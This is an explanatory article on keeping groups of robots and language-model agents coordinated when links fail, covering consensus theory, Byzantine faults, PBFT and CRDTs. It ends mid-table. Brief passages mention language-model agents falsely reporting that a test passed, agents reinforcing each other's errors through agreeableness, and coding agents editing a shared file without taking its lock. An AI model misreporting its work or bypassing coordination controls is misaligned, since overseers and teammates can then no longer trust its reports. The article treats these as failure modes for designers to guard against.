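# Keeping Groups of AI Agents Coordinated and Safe under Intermittent Communication

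## What can go wrong when a group of agents loses contact?

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs, called agents, that work on a common task. Each agent senses, decides and acts by itself but sees only part of the situation, so the group depends on messages about who has taken which job, what each member has observed and whether the plan has changed. In many real groups contact is intermittent, meaning that messages get through for a while, then stop, then resume. Some members may also break down or come under an attacker's control.

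Several research fields have worked on groups that lose contact. Distributed computing studies networks of computers that must behave as one system. Control theory studies how machines use measurements to steer themselves, and swarm robotics studies large numbers of fairly simple robots that follow local rules. More recently, engineers have begun to build groups out of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these groups have much the same problems.

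### Robot teams and language-model agents

Robots lose contact mostly for physical reasons. Radio signals weaken with distance, walls and rock block them, and an adversary can jam them by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The layout of the network also matters. *Innovation From Above* (2026), a notice from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, describes civilian drone swarms that communicate only through one central node, usually a mobile phone mast. If a natural disaster damages the mast, the drones can no longer exchange information, even when flying side by side. Searching for survivors after a disaster is one of the main uses for such swarms, so the drones can lose contact just when they are needed. The institute's engineers are working on a mesh network, in which drones link directly to their neighbours and pass messages from one to the next. They have shown that it works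 in simulation and are now testing it on Bluetooth devices in the laboratory.

Drones can also lose contact when the masts are intact. The German science news service idw described drones that drop off mobile networks because of gaps in coverage, and perhaps also because a drone at high altitude can reach too many masts and keeps switching between them. Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI found another cause in the communication protocols, the rules that regulate the flow of data between drone and controller. If a protocol handles changing data rates poorly, some packets arrive late and others never arrive.

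One disturbance can also affect many robots at once, so failures in a fleet need not be independent. On 25 May 2026, 89 of the 1,000 drones in a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival crashed, six of them onto boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*). According to DroneXL (2026), the operator blamed an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off, which made the drones' positions inaccurate and triggered their automatic failsafes. The operator said the interference was not deliberate. The reported fault was in positioning, so the crash is not a clear example of agents losing contact with each other.

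A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to make its decisions. The program sends the model a description of the situation, and the model replies with a tool call, such as running some code, editing a file or sending a message to another agent. When the model runs on a provider's servers, as it often does, the agent needs a working connection for every decision. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real groups of such agents rarely run inside a single program on one machine. They reach each other, their tools and their models over networks, where messages can go missing and requests can time out, meaning that the sender gives up after a set period.

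Servers can also fail, as they did on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI found a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for about half an hour. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue that disrupted its coding agent Claude Code and the interface through which other companies' programs call Claude. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Public information did not establish a common cause. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) notes that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) documents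 an ordinary incident on 6 May 2026, in which about 80 minutes passed between the company's first notice and the all-clear.

How a provider's failure affects a group of agents depends on which agents share that provider. If they all call the same model, a full outage stops them all at once. An "elevated error rate" is less clear-cut because some requests still succeed, so an agent may answer one message and miss the next.

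*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that a team of language-model agents shares with a network of computers: its members work from local information, exchange messages, act at the same time, and can fail. The researchers also say that the match is imperfect. Computers in a classical distributed system exchange messages in a fixed format, whereas language-model agents write to each other in ordinary language, which is open to interpretation. But the match is close enough for the vocabulary of distributed computing to be useful for both kinds of group.

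### Loss, delay, partition and stale information

A communication graph shows which agents can receive messages from which others at a given moment. *V* is the set of agents, and *E(t)* is the set of links that work at time *t*. The pair (*j*, *i*) belongs to *E(t)* if agent *i* can receive messages from agent *j*. The order matters because a robot with a weak transmitter may receive messages from neighbours that can't receive its own. In the drone swarm with a single mast, every link runs to or from the mast, so losing the mast cuts each drone off from all the others. In a mesh, the same drones have several routes to each other, so one failure does less damage.

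Four conditions can spoil communication over such a graph. The first three concern messages that fail to arrive on time.

- *Loss*: a message never arrives, though later messages on the same link may.
- *Delay*: the message arrives, but later than the receiver needed or expected it.
- *Partition*: the graph breaks into two or more groups with no working route between them. Members of each group can still talk among themselves, and may not realise that anything has happened.
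- *Stale information*: an agent holds information that was true when it arrived and has since changed.

While an agent waits for a reply, it cannot tell whether a message was lost, a message was delayed, or the network is partitioned, because it observes only silence in each case. Zhou and colleagues tested this on language-model agents by disturbing the underlying network and recording what the agents observed. Lost packets, uneven delays, temporary partitions and broken connections all led to timeouts, as did other faults. The same fixed delay also produced a late message in some runs and a timeout in others. Zhou and colleagues therefore classify the cause of a fault separately from the symptom that the receiving agent sees.

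An agent's information can become outdated even when no message has failed. In the mesh network that Fraunhofer IIS describes, each drone regularly sends out a short "I'm here" signal, which its neighbours record in a table. With updates every few seconds, the tables together give an almost complete picture of the network. But a drone that flies out of range just after an update stays in its neighbours' tables for a while, and messages sent using that entry don't arrive.

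An agent that receives no reply will usually send its message again, which can lead the receiver to carry out the same request twice. This can happen when the first request arrived but its acknowledgement was lost, and the receiver cannot recognise the second copy as a repeat. Messages between language-model agents can also arrive incomplete or altered and still read normally, so no error appears.

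### Faulty members and uncertain timing

The discussion so far assumes that every agent is honest and working properly. Researchers in distributed computing classify faults by how badly an agent can behave. In a *crash fault*, an agent stops and sends nothing more, for example because a robot's battery runs out or a program exits. In a *Byzantine fault*, an agent may do anything, including telling different members different things. (The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.) A method that tolerates Byzantine faults therefore has to work against the most damaging behaviour possible, whatever its cause.

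A *compromised agent*, one under an attacker's influence, usually counts as Byzantine. A language-model agent that no one has attacked may too. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that these agents can hallucinate, producing false statements without warning, and that the errors can spread through a team. If an agent reports that a test passed when it never ran the test, it has not crashed, but its teammates receive a false report whether or not an attacker caused it. Designers normally choose the largest number of faulty agents, *f*, that their method should withstand. The guarantee no longer holds beyond that number, and a single cause, such as an outage at a shared provider, can make more than *f* agents fail at once.

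Whether the other members can detect a crash depends on timing. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) distinguishes three kinds of system. A *synchronous* system has known upper limits on how long a message takes (Δ) and on how much the members' working speeds can differ (Φ). An *asynchronous* system has no such limits. *Partial synchrony* lies in between. In one version, the limits exist but no one knows them in advance; in another, they are known but hold only from some unknown moment onwards.

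Timing assumptions determine whether an agent can tell a crash from a delay. Suppose a message takes at most 2 seconds, a working agent answers within 1 second, and no messages are lost. An agent that has not answered a question after 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 seconds has then certainly crashed. In an asynchronous system, no waiting time is long enough to be certain, because the reply might still be on its way. Under partial synchrony, an agent can set a time limit and lengthen it after each false alarm. It will wrongly suspect working agents for a while, but its suspicions become accurate once the network is stable.

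Time limits are hard to set for language-model agents because an agent that is still busy on a hard task can look, from outside, much like one that has died. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at the software company Cursor in which hundreds of coding agents worked on a single project, and some occasionally ran for far too long.

### Consensus, and what "safe" means

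Many coordination problems come down to getting the group to settle on one answer, such as who does a job or whether to call it off. Distributed computing calls this problem *consensus*. In the version that Dwork and colleagues set out, each of *N* processors begins with its own value and they exchange messages in order to agree. A solution has to meet three conditions:

- *Agreement*: no two correct agents decide on different values.
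- *Validity*: the decision is a permitted one. A common version of the rule requires that if all correct agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- *Termination*: every correct agent eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are *safety properties*, which guarantee that something bad never happens. Termination is a *liveness property*, which guarantees that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness* that, under their formal definition of a property, every property of a program's behaviour combines a safety property with a liveness property.

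A safety property is violated at an identifiable moment, but a liveness property is not, since the good event might still come. This makes pure liveness a rather weak guarantee in practice. A group that must eventually deliver medicine has not violated that requirement even if the medicine hasn't arrived after a year. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because the group violates it when it misses the deadline. The software newsletter Computer Things says that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is true of a program waiting for input, but less clearly true of a drone in the air, because its battery drains while it hovers.

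Unreliable timing makes it hard to guarantee both safety and progress. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer's *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* starts from the result that no method can guarantee consensus in a completely asynchronous system if even one member may fail. Under partial synchrony, a system can maintain safety at all times and make progress during periods of stability, as DISC (2007), a distributed computing conference, noted when it awarded a prize to the partial-synchrony paper. Such a system may stall while the network is bad, but its members won't make conflicting decisions.

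A group of agents can be "safe" in this technical sense and still do harm. Suppose that every member receives a forged instruction to delete a hospital's patient records. If all of them propose deletion and promptly decide on it, they satisfy agreement, validity and termination, but the records are still lost. A rule that no agent ever deletes records without a named person's approval is also a safety property, but a designer has to think of it and add it to the requirements, because consensus does not include it. Mieczkowski and colleagues also warn that language model agents can reinforce each other's wrong conclusions by being too agreeable. Unanimity among them is then weaker evidence that the answer is right.

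### Seven agents and a split network

In a hypothetical hospital, seven delivery robots, numbered 1 to 7, share a list of jobs. (The example would also work with seven programs that share a list of invoices to pay.) An attacker controls agents 4 and 7. The other five are honest and have not identified which agents are compromised. Then the wireless link between two wings of the building fails, separating agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 from agents 5, 6 and 7. Agents in the same wing can still exchange messages.

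Before the split, agent 3 took the job of bringing a dose of medicine to a ward. Agents 5 and 6 now hear nothing from agent 3 and conclude that it has crashed, so agent 5 takes over the job. Agent 3 is still working normally, and the ward receives two doses. Neither robot broke a rule, but agent 5 mistook a partition for a crash because it could not tell them apart. Agent 7 can make this mistake more likely by claiming that it saw agent 3 break down.

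Another job goes undone when agent 6, which is supposed to carry blood samples to the laboratory, runs low on battery. It sends a message handing the job to agent 2 and removes the job from its own list, but the link fails before the message arrives. Agent 6 now has the job recorded as agent 2's, while agent 2 has no record of it. Agent 6 could instead keep the job until agent 2 confirms. But if the request arrives and the confirmation is lost, both agents hold the job and may do it twice. A compromised agent can leave work undone more simply, by claiming a job, doing nothing and reporting success.

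Something similar happened among Cursor's coding agents, without a partition. The agents chose their tasks through a shared file. To stop two agents from taking the same task, the system used a lock, a marker that only one agent may hold at a time. Lin reports that some agents failed while holding the lock and that others changed the file without acquiring it. The first error can block work that no one is doing, and the second removes the protection against duplicates. Cursor later added that the agents did not understand what holding a lock meant, and that more prompting did not help.

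Finally, a doctor cancels a delivery, but the cancellation reaches only the first wing. Agent 5, in the other wing, received the original order before the split and carries it out. Its information was correct when it arrived but is now out of date. Even in the first wing, the news may not spread correctly, because agent 4 can tell agent 1 that the order was cancelled and tell agent 2 that it still stands.

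The honest agents could rule out double deliveries and cancelled deliveries by halting whenever they lose contact with the other wing, but the patients would then receive nothing until someone repaired the link. If both wings keep working, they get more done but do some of it wrongly. A compromise is to let one wing continue while the other waits. The agents then need a rule that both wings can apply without exchanging messages to pick the same wing, and that still works when one member in each wing may be lying.

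## What can a group still agree on when messages are lost and some members lie?

No rule can keep both wings of the hospital working and also prevent every double delivery. Computer scientists have proved several impossibility results like this since the 1970s. Each depends on particular assumptions about the network and how members fail, and dropping one of them often makes the problem solvable.

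### Two generals and one messenger

The simplest result concerns a problem with only two parties, both honest. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits the problem to *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978). Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour for the trip but may get lost or captured.

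General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A couldn't tell whether that message arrived.

No number of messages removes the doubt. Suppose that some exchange were enough, and take the one with the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message never comes. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have done. This contradicts the choice of the shortest exchange. (An exchange with no delivered messages can't work either, because B would never have heard of the plan.)

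Halpern and Moses explain the difficulty in terms of what the generals know. In their theory, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed. Write *Eφ* for "everyone in the group knows *φ*", *E²φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*", and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* if all of these hold at once, without end:

*Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …*

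"Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment" proves that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, the attack must be common knowledge between them. It also proves that if messages may always fail to arrive, communication creates no common knowledge that the group would have lacked without it. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "knows that the other knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many, so a correct protocol never lets the generals attack.

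The blood samples in the hospital pose the same problem. Agent 6 should drop the job if and only if agent 2 takes it. It doesn't help that the two actions can happen at different times, because Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow. If the link may stay down for good, no series of confirmations can guarantee that exactly one robot ends up with the job. The designer has to choose whether a failed handover should leave two robots with the job or none.

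Despite this result, agents can still succeed with high probability. If each copy of a message had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting lost, five copies would all fail only once in 100,000 attempts. But a broken link between two wings stops every copy, so this calculation is of little use in a partition. Reliable delivery helps more than sending extra copies. If all messages arrive within a known time *ε* and the agents share a clock, a message stamped with its sending time becomes common knowledge *ε* after that time. Real clocks are never perfectly synchronized, and Halpern and Moses prove that any such imprecision prevents new common knowledge in the strict sense. But agents can still act within a short, known interval of each other, which is enough for most practical purposes.

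### One possible crash

Consensus is a weaker requirement than the generals' problem, since members may decide at different times. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) also assumes a much better network, in which every message eventually arrives, exactly once and unaltered. At most one process (a running program) may crash, and none of them lies. But the system is asynchronous and has no clocks, so no process can tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. Each process starts with 0 or 1, and the group has to settle on one of the two. The paper proves that every protocol that never produces conflicting decisions has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

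The proof tracks when the outcome becomes fixed. A configuration is a snapshot of the whole system, including messages still in transit. It is *bivalent* if the group could still decide on either 0 or 1.

Some starting configuration must be bivalent. Suppose instead that the starting values always determined the result. Some set of values would lead to 0 and another to 1, and changing the value of one process at a time would turn the first set into the second. At some step, changing the value of a single process *p* would flip the result. But if *p* crashed before doing anything, the remaining processes would observe the same events in both cases and reach the same decision, so the starting values cannot have determined the result in both.

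The group can also stay bivalent for as long as messages keep arriving in an unlucky order. Suppose a message is waiting for process *p* in a bivalent configuration, and delivering it, now or later, would always fix the result. There would then be two configurations, one step apart, such that delivering the message fixes 0 in one and 1 in the other. If a different process takes that step, the step and the delivery can happen in either order, so a result fixed on 0 could change to 1, which is a contradiction. If *p* itself takes the step, the other processes must be able to decide while *p* is paused, because it may have crashed. But the result would still depend on what *p* does when it resumes, which is also a contradiction. So there is always some order of events that delivers the message and leaves the result open.

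Repeating this for each process in turn gives an endless run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, yet none decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the protocol can't wait for every process.

The theorem shows that an endless run is possible, but a protocol can still decide quickly almost every time without violating safety. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later. For practical systems, they suggest either making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring a decision only "with probability 1".

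### Consistent answers or prompt ones

A group that shares a job list faces another limit even if no member ever fails. Eric Brewer conjectured in a talk in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all together, and the result now goes by the name CAP. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, gave the terms exact meanings and proved it:

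- *Consistency*: the copies behave like a single copy that handles one request at a time. Anyone who reads the data after an update has finished gets that update or a later one.
- *Availability*: every request to a working member eventually receives a response.
- *Partition tolerance*: the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof needs only two groups and a broken link between them. Suppose a doctor in one wing cancels a delivery. Availability requires the robots there to accept the cancellation, although they can't reach the other wing. Later, a nurse in the other wing asks whether the delivery is still on. Availability requires the robots in that wing to answer, and they have received exactly the same messages as if no one had cancelled it, so they wrongly say yes.

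A system can have any two of the properties at once. One designated robot could keep the official list while the others forward every request to it. The answers are then always consistent, but a robot that can't reach the designated robot can't answer. Alternatively, every robot could answer from its own copy of the list, which may be out of date.

Clocks help when the network is not partitioned, though they do not remove the conflict during a partition. In an asynchronous network, a member that must always answer cannot guarantee consistent answers even when every message arrives, because it may have to answer before a slow one does. Suppose that messages either arrive within *t_msg* or are lost, and that handling one takes at most *t_local*. A robot can then ask the list-keeper, wait for 2*t_msg* + *t_local*, and use its own copy only if no reply has come. Its answers are stale only when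 a message has been lost. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a version in which members keep resending updates. If the network then loses no messages for longer than a set time *t*, later reads reflect every update that finished before that interval. The designer can therefore limit how long stale data remains after the network recovers, but not how long the partition lasts.

### Waiting, tossing coins and counting votes

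Partial synchrony avoids the Fischer-Lynch-Paterson result by assuming that message delays eventually become bounded, at an unknown moment that Dwork and colleagues call the *global stabilisation time*. The delays need to stay bounded only until the protocol finishes. Dwork and colleagues also show why a protocol that always solves consensus under this assumption remains safe if the assumption fails. If two members made conflicting decisions, the network could still stabilise afterwards, and the protocol would then have failed in a run that it was supposed to handle.

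Their protocol for crash faults needs *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 members, of which at most *f* crash. The members take turns as coordinator:

1. Each member tells the coordinator which values it finds acceptable.
2. If at least *n* − *f* members accept some value *v*, the coordinator proposes it.
3. Members that receive the proposal *lock* *v*, meaning that they will not accept any other value for the time being, and send an acknowledgement.
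4. The coordinator decides on *v* once *f* + 1 members have acknowledged it.

With five members and *f* = 2, both thresholds are three. Once three members have locked *v*, only two are left to accept a different value, which would need three. Members tell each other about their locks, and a member releases its lock if it learns of a conflicting one that is at least as recent. This cannot undo a lock on a value that someone has decided. When the coordinator crashes or messages go missing, the group moves on to the next coordinator. After stabilisation, all correct members decide within 4(*n* + 1) rounds.

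This is an example of a *majority quorum*. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that member prevents them from making conflicting decisions. Dwork and colleagues also prove that a smaller group isn't enough. If *n* ≤ 2*f*, one can divide the members into two groups of at most *f* each. Each group has to be able to decide alone, because the other group may have crashed entirely. If both groups are alive and the messages between them are just slow, they can reach opposite decisions.

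Randomisation is another way to deal with endless indecision. In 1983, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which members that see no sufficiently clear result in a round of voting toss coins to choose their next votes. The endless run that Fischer and colleagues construct depends on knowing how each process will react to each message, and coin tosses can't be predicted. Sooner or later enough tosses agree, so the chance of continuing forever is zero. However, there is no fixed deadline, and the members still need a quorum because those in one wing of a hospital can't learn from coin tosses what the other wing has decided.

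### Why lying members raise the number to 3*f* + 1

Majority quorums rely on the member they share to behave consistently, but a Byzantine member may not. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows the difficulty using three generals, one of whom is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

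Suppose lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 has the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

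Four generals can reach agreement despite one traitor, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what order they received and follow the majority. Lamport and colleagues extend the three-general argument to larger groups by letting each general stand for up to a third of the members, which shows that tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals. The minimum is the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, so groups that reach approximate agreement by averaging also have to limit the influence of liars.

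The same bound follows from counting votes. Let *q* be the number of votes needed for a decision. Up to *f* members may stay silent, so the group can only be sure of making progress if

*q* ≤ *n* − *f*.

Two quorums of size *q* share at least 2*q* − *n* members. Up to *f* of these may vote both ways, so the overlap is certain to contain an honest member only if

2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.

Putting the largest permitted *q* into the second condition gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* ≥ *f* + 1, which simplifies to *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. For *f* = 2, the smallest group has seven members. Its quorum must be five, because the first condition allows at most five and the second requires at least five.

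Signed messages can remove the bound, but only if the network is reliable. A digital signature is a code that others can check but cannot forge. If a commander sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, they catch the lie when they compare the signed orders. Both lieutenants then have the same two orders and can apply the same rule, such as retreating if the orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues' protocol for signed messages works with any number of traitors. The generals don't all need direct links to each other, as long as the loyal ones form a connected network among themselves.

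This protocol assumes that every message between loyal generals arrives and that they can detect when one is missing. In practice, detecting a missing message requires known time limits, so the network must be synchronous. A signature proves only who sent a value, not that it is true. Dishonest members can sign false observations, so a group that votes on what its members have observed still needs an honest majority.

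Under partial synchrony, signatures do not lower the bound. Dwork and colleagues prove this by dividing up to 3*f* members into groups P, Q and R, each with at most *f* members. P and Q must be able to decide without R, which may have crashed, and Q and R must be able to decide without P. Suppose everyone in Q is compromised and messages between P and R are very slow. Q behaves towards P as if it had started with the value 0 and towards R as if it had started with 1, so P decides 0 and R decides 1. Every message from Q carries a genuine signature. P and R could expose the contradiction by comparing messages, but both decide before they can do so.

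These are the smallest groups for which Dwork and colleagues list a guaranteed solution. "Partially synchronous" here applies to both message delays and working speeds.

| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any size | 2*f* + 1 | none |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any size | 3*f* + 1 | none |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | none |

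The middle column applies to a group with intermittent contact. If some members may lie, the designer has to plan for 3*f* + 1 members, whether or not they sign their messages.

### One decision, step by step

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) built a working system based on this bound. The system, usually called PBFT, keeps identical copies of a service on several computers, called replicas, and makes sure that all honest replicas carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica, the *primary*, proposes the order, and the others are backups. The period under one primary is called a *view*.

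The seven hospital robots could use it to maintain their job list. Suppose the network is working, *f* is 2, agent 1 is the primary, and a computer on the ward wants agent 3 to fetch some medicine.

1. *Request.* The ward computer signs the request and sends it to agent 1. A timestamp lets the robots recognise a repeated request, so that they do not carry it out twice.
2. *Pre-prepare.* Agent 1 gives the request the next number in the order, say 12. It sends the other six a signed message that ties number 12 to this request.
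3. *Prepare.* Each backup checks the signatures and checks that it has not already accepted a different request as number 12 in this view. It then sends a prepare message to everyone. A robot regards the request as *prepared* when it holds the primary's message and 2*f* = 4 matching prepare messages from different backups. Five of the seven robots have then supported it.
4. *Commit.* A robot that has prepared the request sends a commit message to everyone. Once it has 2*f* + 1 = 5 matching commits, including its own, and has carried out requests 1 to 11, it enters agent 3's name in its copy of the list.
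5. *Reply.* Each robot sends the result to the ward computer, which accepts it after *f* + 1 = 3 robots have sent the same answer. At most two can be lying, so at least one of the three is honest.

The prepare step protects the group against a dishonest primary. If agent 1 proposed two different requests as number 12, each would need the support of five robots. Two groups of five out of seven share at least three robots, and at least one of those is honest. An honest robot never supports two requests under the same number in one view, so at most one of the two requests can succeed.

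The commit step is necessary because the primary may change. A robot that has prepared a request does not yet know whether others have too. If it acted immediately and the group then replaced the primary, the new primary might never learn about the request and could give number 12 to another one. Five commits show that at least three honest robots have prepared the request, which is enough to carry it into the next view.

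Each backup starts a timer when it starts waiting for a request to go through. If the timer runs out, the backup stops cooperating with the current primary and sends everyone a view-change message, with proof of the requests it has prepared. The next robot in a fixed rotation becomes primary after collecting these messages from five robots, itself included. It must propose the prepared requests again under their old numbers. Three honest robots hold the proof for request 12, and 3 + 5 is more than 7, so at least one of them is among the five. The other robots check the new primary's proposals against the same signed messages. A change takes complaints from at least *f* + 1 = 3 robots, so two compromised robots cannot force one on their own. Each unsuccessful view doubles the waiting time before the next change.

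Timers affect only progress, so honest replicas never carry out different requests under the same number, however unreliable the network is. The group resumes work once delays stop growing faster than the timeouts. To measure the slowdown, Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system, which was 3% slower than the standard one on their benchmark. They tested normal operation, and the software did not yet include view changes or the resending of lost messages.

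The guarantee depends on more than the size of the group. Replicas must fail independently, so Castro and Liskov recommend running them on different code and operating systems under different administrators. Replicas must also be deterministic, so that the same request in the same state always gives the same result, and honest ones must follow the protocol exactly. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents do so. PBFT also doesn't check whether a request is sensible, so an attacker who hijacks an authorised client can still do harm. Castro and Liskov limit this damage with access controls, but they don't solve the problem of a compromised replica leaking the data it stores.

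### The seven agents vote

The link between the wings is down, leaving honest agents 1, 2 and 3 in one wing and honest agents 5 and 6 in the other. In the first case, which favors the attacker, agents 4 and 7 can reach both wings over a mobile connection but pass on nothing that would help the honest robots. The honest robots in the first wing would keep agent 3 on the medicine job. Those in the second wing treat agent 3 as crashed and would give the job to agent 5.

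Suppose the robots require a simple majority, a quorum of four. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 vote for agent 3, and agents 4, 5, 6 and 7 vote for agent 5. Each side has four votes, so the ward gets two doses. The quorums overlap only in agent 4, which voted for both.

With a quorum of five, the second wing can gather at most four votes and cannot decide. The first wing can reach five, but only if the compromised robots, 4 and 7, both vote. The two wings therefore cannot make conflicting decisions, but the compromised pair can block all decisions by staying silent. Once the link is back, the five honest robots can form a quorum by themselves.

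In the original version of the split, agents 4 and 7 can each reach only their own wing, so the first wing has four votes and the second has three. Neither wing can reach a quorum of five, so everyone halts, whatever the compromised robots do.

| Who can exchange votes | Quorum of 4 | Quorum of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 with both 4 and 7 | decides if 4 or 7 votes | decides only if both vote |
| 5, 6 with both 4 and 7 | decides if both vote | cannot decide |
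| 1, 2, 3 with 4 only | decides if 4 votes | cannot decide |
| 5, 6 with 7 only | cannot decide | cannot decide |

With a quorum of four, one wing of the hospital could have carried on safely in the clean split. But the honest robots have to fix the rule beforehand, and they can't tell from inside a wing which kind of split they are in, so protecting themselves in the worse kind means giving up progress in the milder one.

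Removing silent robots from the count would let both wings resume work, but with separate job lists. The larger wing's four members would become a group of four with a quorum of three, and the robots in the other wing could shrink their group in the same way. Castro and Liskov criticise two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, for a similar weakness. An attacker could delay honest members until the others classified them as faulty and excluded them, which is usually easier than taking them over.

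Adding robots is safer. In a group of exactly 3*f* + 1 with *f* members compromised, the 2*f* + 1 honest members are just enough for a quorum, so losing one of them can stop the group. Castro and Liskov avoid extra replicas because adding them slows the system down without raising the number of faults it tolerates. A group that expects partitions has a reason to accept the slowdown. With 13 robots and *f* still at 2, any two quorums of eight share at least three members, one of whom must be honest. Eleven of the robots are honest, so if three of those are cut off and both compromised robots stay silent, the remaining eight can still form a quorum and continue.

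### Records that merge without a vote

Some shared information needs no agreement in advance. *Conflict-free replicated data types*, or CRDTs, are data structures that each agent can update alone and merge later. The simplest is a set to which agents only add entries. Each wing can keep a set of completed deliveries during the partition, and when contact returns the robots combine the two sets. The order of merging makes no difference, and neither does merging the same copy twice, so late and repeated messages do no harm. In mathematical terms, the merge operation is commutative, associative and idempotent:

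*A ∪ B = B ∪ A*,  (*A ∪ B*) *∪ C = A ∪* (*B ∪ C*),  *A ∪ A = A*.

Any two robots that have received the same updates therefore hold the same set.

Merging counts takes slightly more care. If both wings add one to a shared total of 10, each has 11, and the correct total of 12 can't be worked out from those two numbers. A CRDT counter avoids this by keeping a separate count for each robot, which only that robot can raise. A merge takes the larger value for each robot, and the total is the sum over all robots. Cancellations can merge too, for example under a rule that a cancelled order stays cancelled whatever else arrives.

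CRDTs fit the available, partition-tolerant side of the choice that Gilbert and Lynch describe. Every robot can read and write at any time, but sometimes reads old data. CRDTs guarantee that all copies end up the same, but not that they are right. A compromised robot can record a delivery it never made, and merging spreads the false entry to everyone. If entries are signed, the others can at least see which robot made it.

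They also can't enforce a limit that depends on what others are doing at the same moment, such as "only one robot may take this job". If robot 3 claims the job in the first wing and robot 5 claims it in the second, each wing's list contains one claim and satisfies the rule, but the merged list contains two. A tie-breaking rule can then pick the robot with the lower number, and every copy will name robot 3 as the winner, but by then the ward has received both doses. The same happens if each wing promises a patient the last unit of blood in a shared store. If the store held ten units, the robots could divide them between the wings while still in contact, and each wing could then use its own share without asking. A single unit, or a job that only one robot may do, can't be divided, so the group has to agree who gets it before anyone acts.

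## Can agents that hear only their neighbours settle on a common value?

The seven hospital robots can run PBFT because, when the network works, each can send messages to all the others. In a larger fleet, a robot may hear only the few others within radio range and may not know how many robots there are. It then cannot count the whole group's votes.

Robots can agree on a common speed, a meeting point or a shared estimate of the temperature without voting. Each starts with its own number and repeatedly moves it towards the numbers it hears. The aim is *asymptotic consensus*, in which the agents' values get arbitrarily close together but may never become exactly equal. This is a weaker result than PBFT provides, because no agent ever announces a final decision, but it is enough for tasks in which a small difference does no harm.

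### Averaging over a changing network

The simplest method is averaging. At each step, agent *i* replaces its value with

*x_i[t+1] = Σ w_ij[t] x_j[t]*,

where the sum covers agent *i* itself and its neighbours, meaning the agents it can hear directly at step *t*. The weights *w_ij* add up to 1, and none is smaller than some fixed positive number *α*. An agent with *d* neighbours can simply give every value, including its own, the weight 1/(1 + *d*), which requires no knowledge of the rest of the network. The minimum weight is there because agents that paid each other less and less attention could stop moving before they agreed.

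*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, summarises when averaging works. On a fixed network, at least one agent's information must be able to reach everyone else, directly or through others. On a changing network, the values converge if time can be divided into windows of limited length and the links that worked at some point in each window, taken together, meet this condition. The network need not meet it at any single moment. Ali Jadbabaie, Jie Lin and Stephen Morse proved a version of this for two-way links in 2003. Luc Moreau and, separately, Wei Ren and Randal Beard published results for one-way links in 2005.

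Suppose robots A, B and C start with the values 0, 8 and 16. A and B are in contact at odd steps, B and C at even steps, and A and C never.

| Step | Working link | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | A–B | 4 | 4 | 16 |
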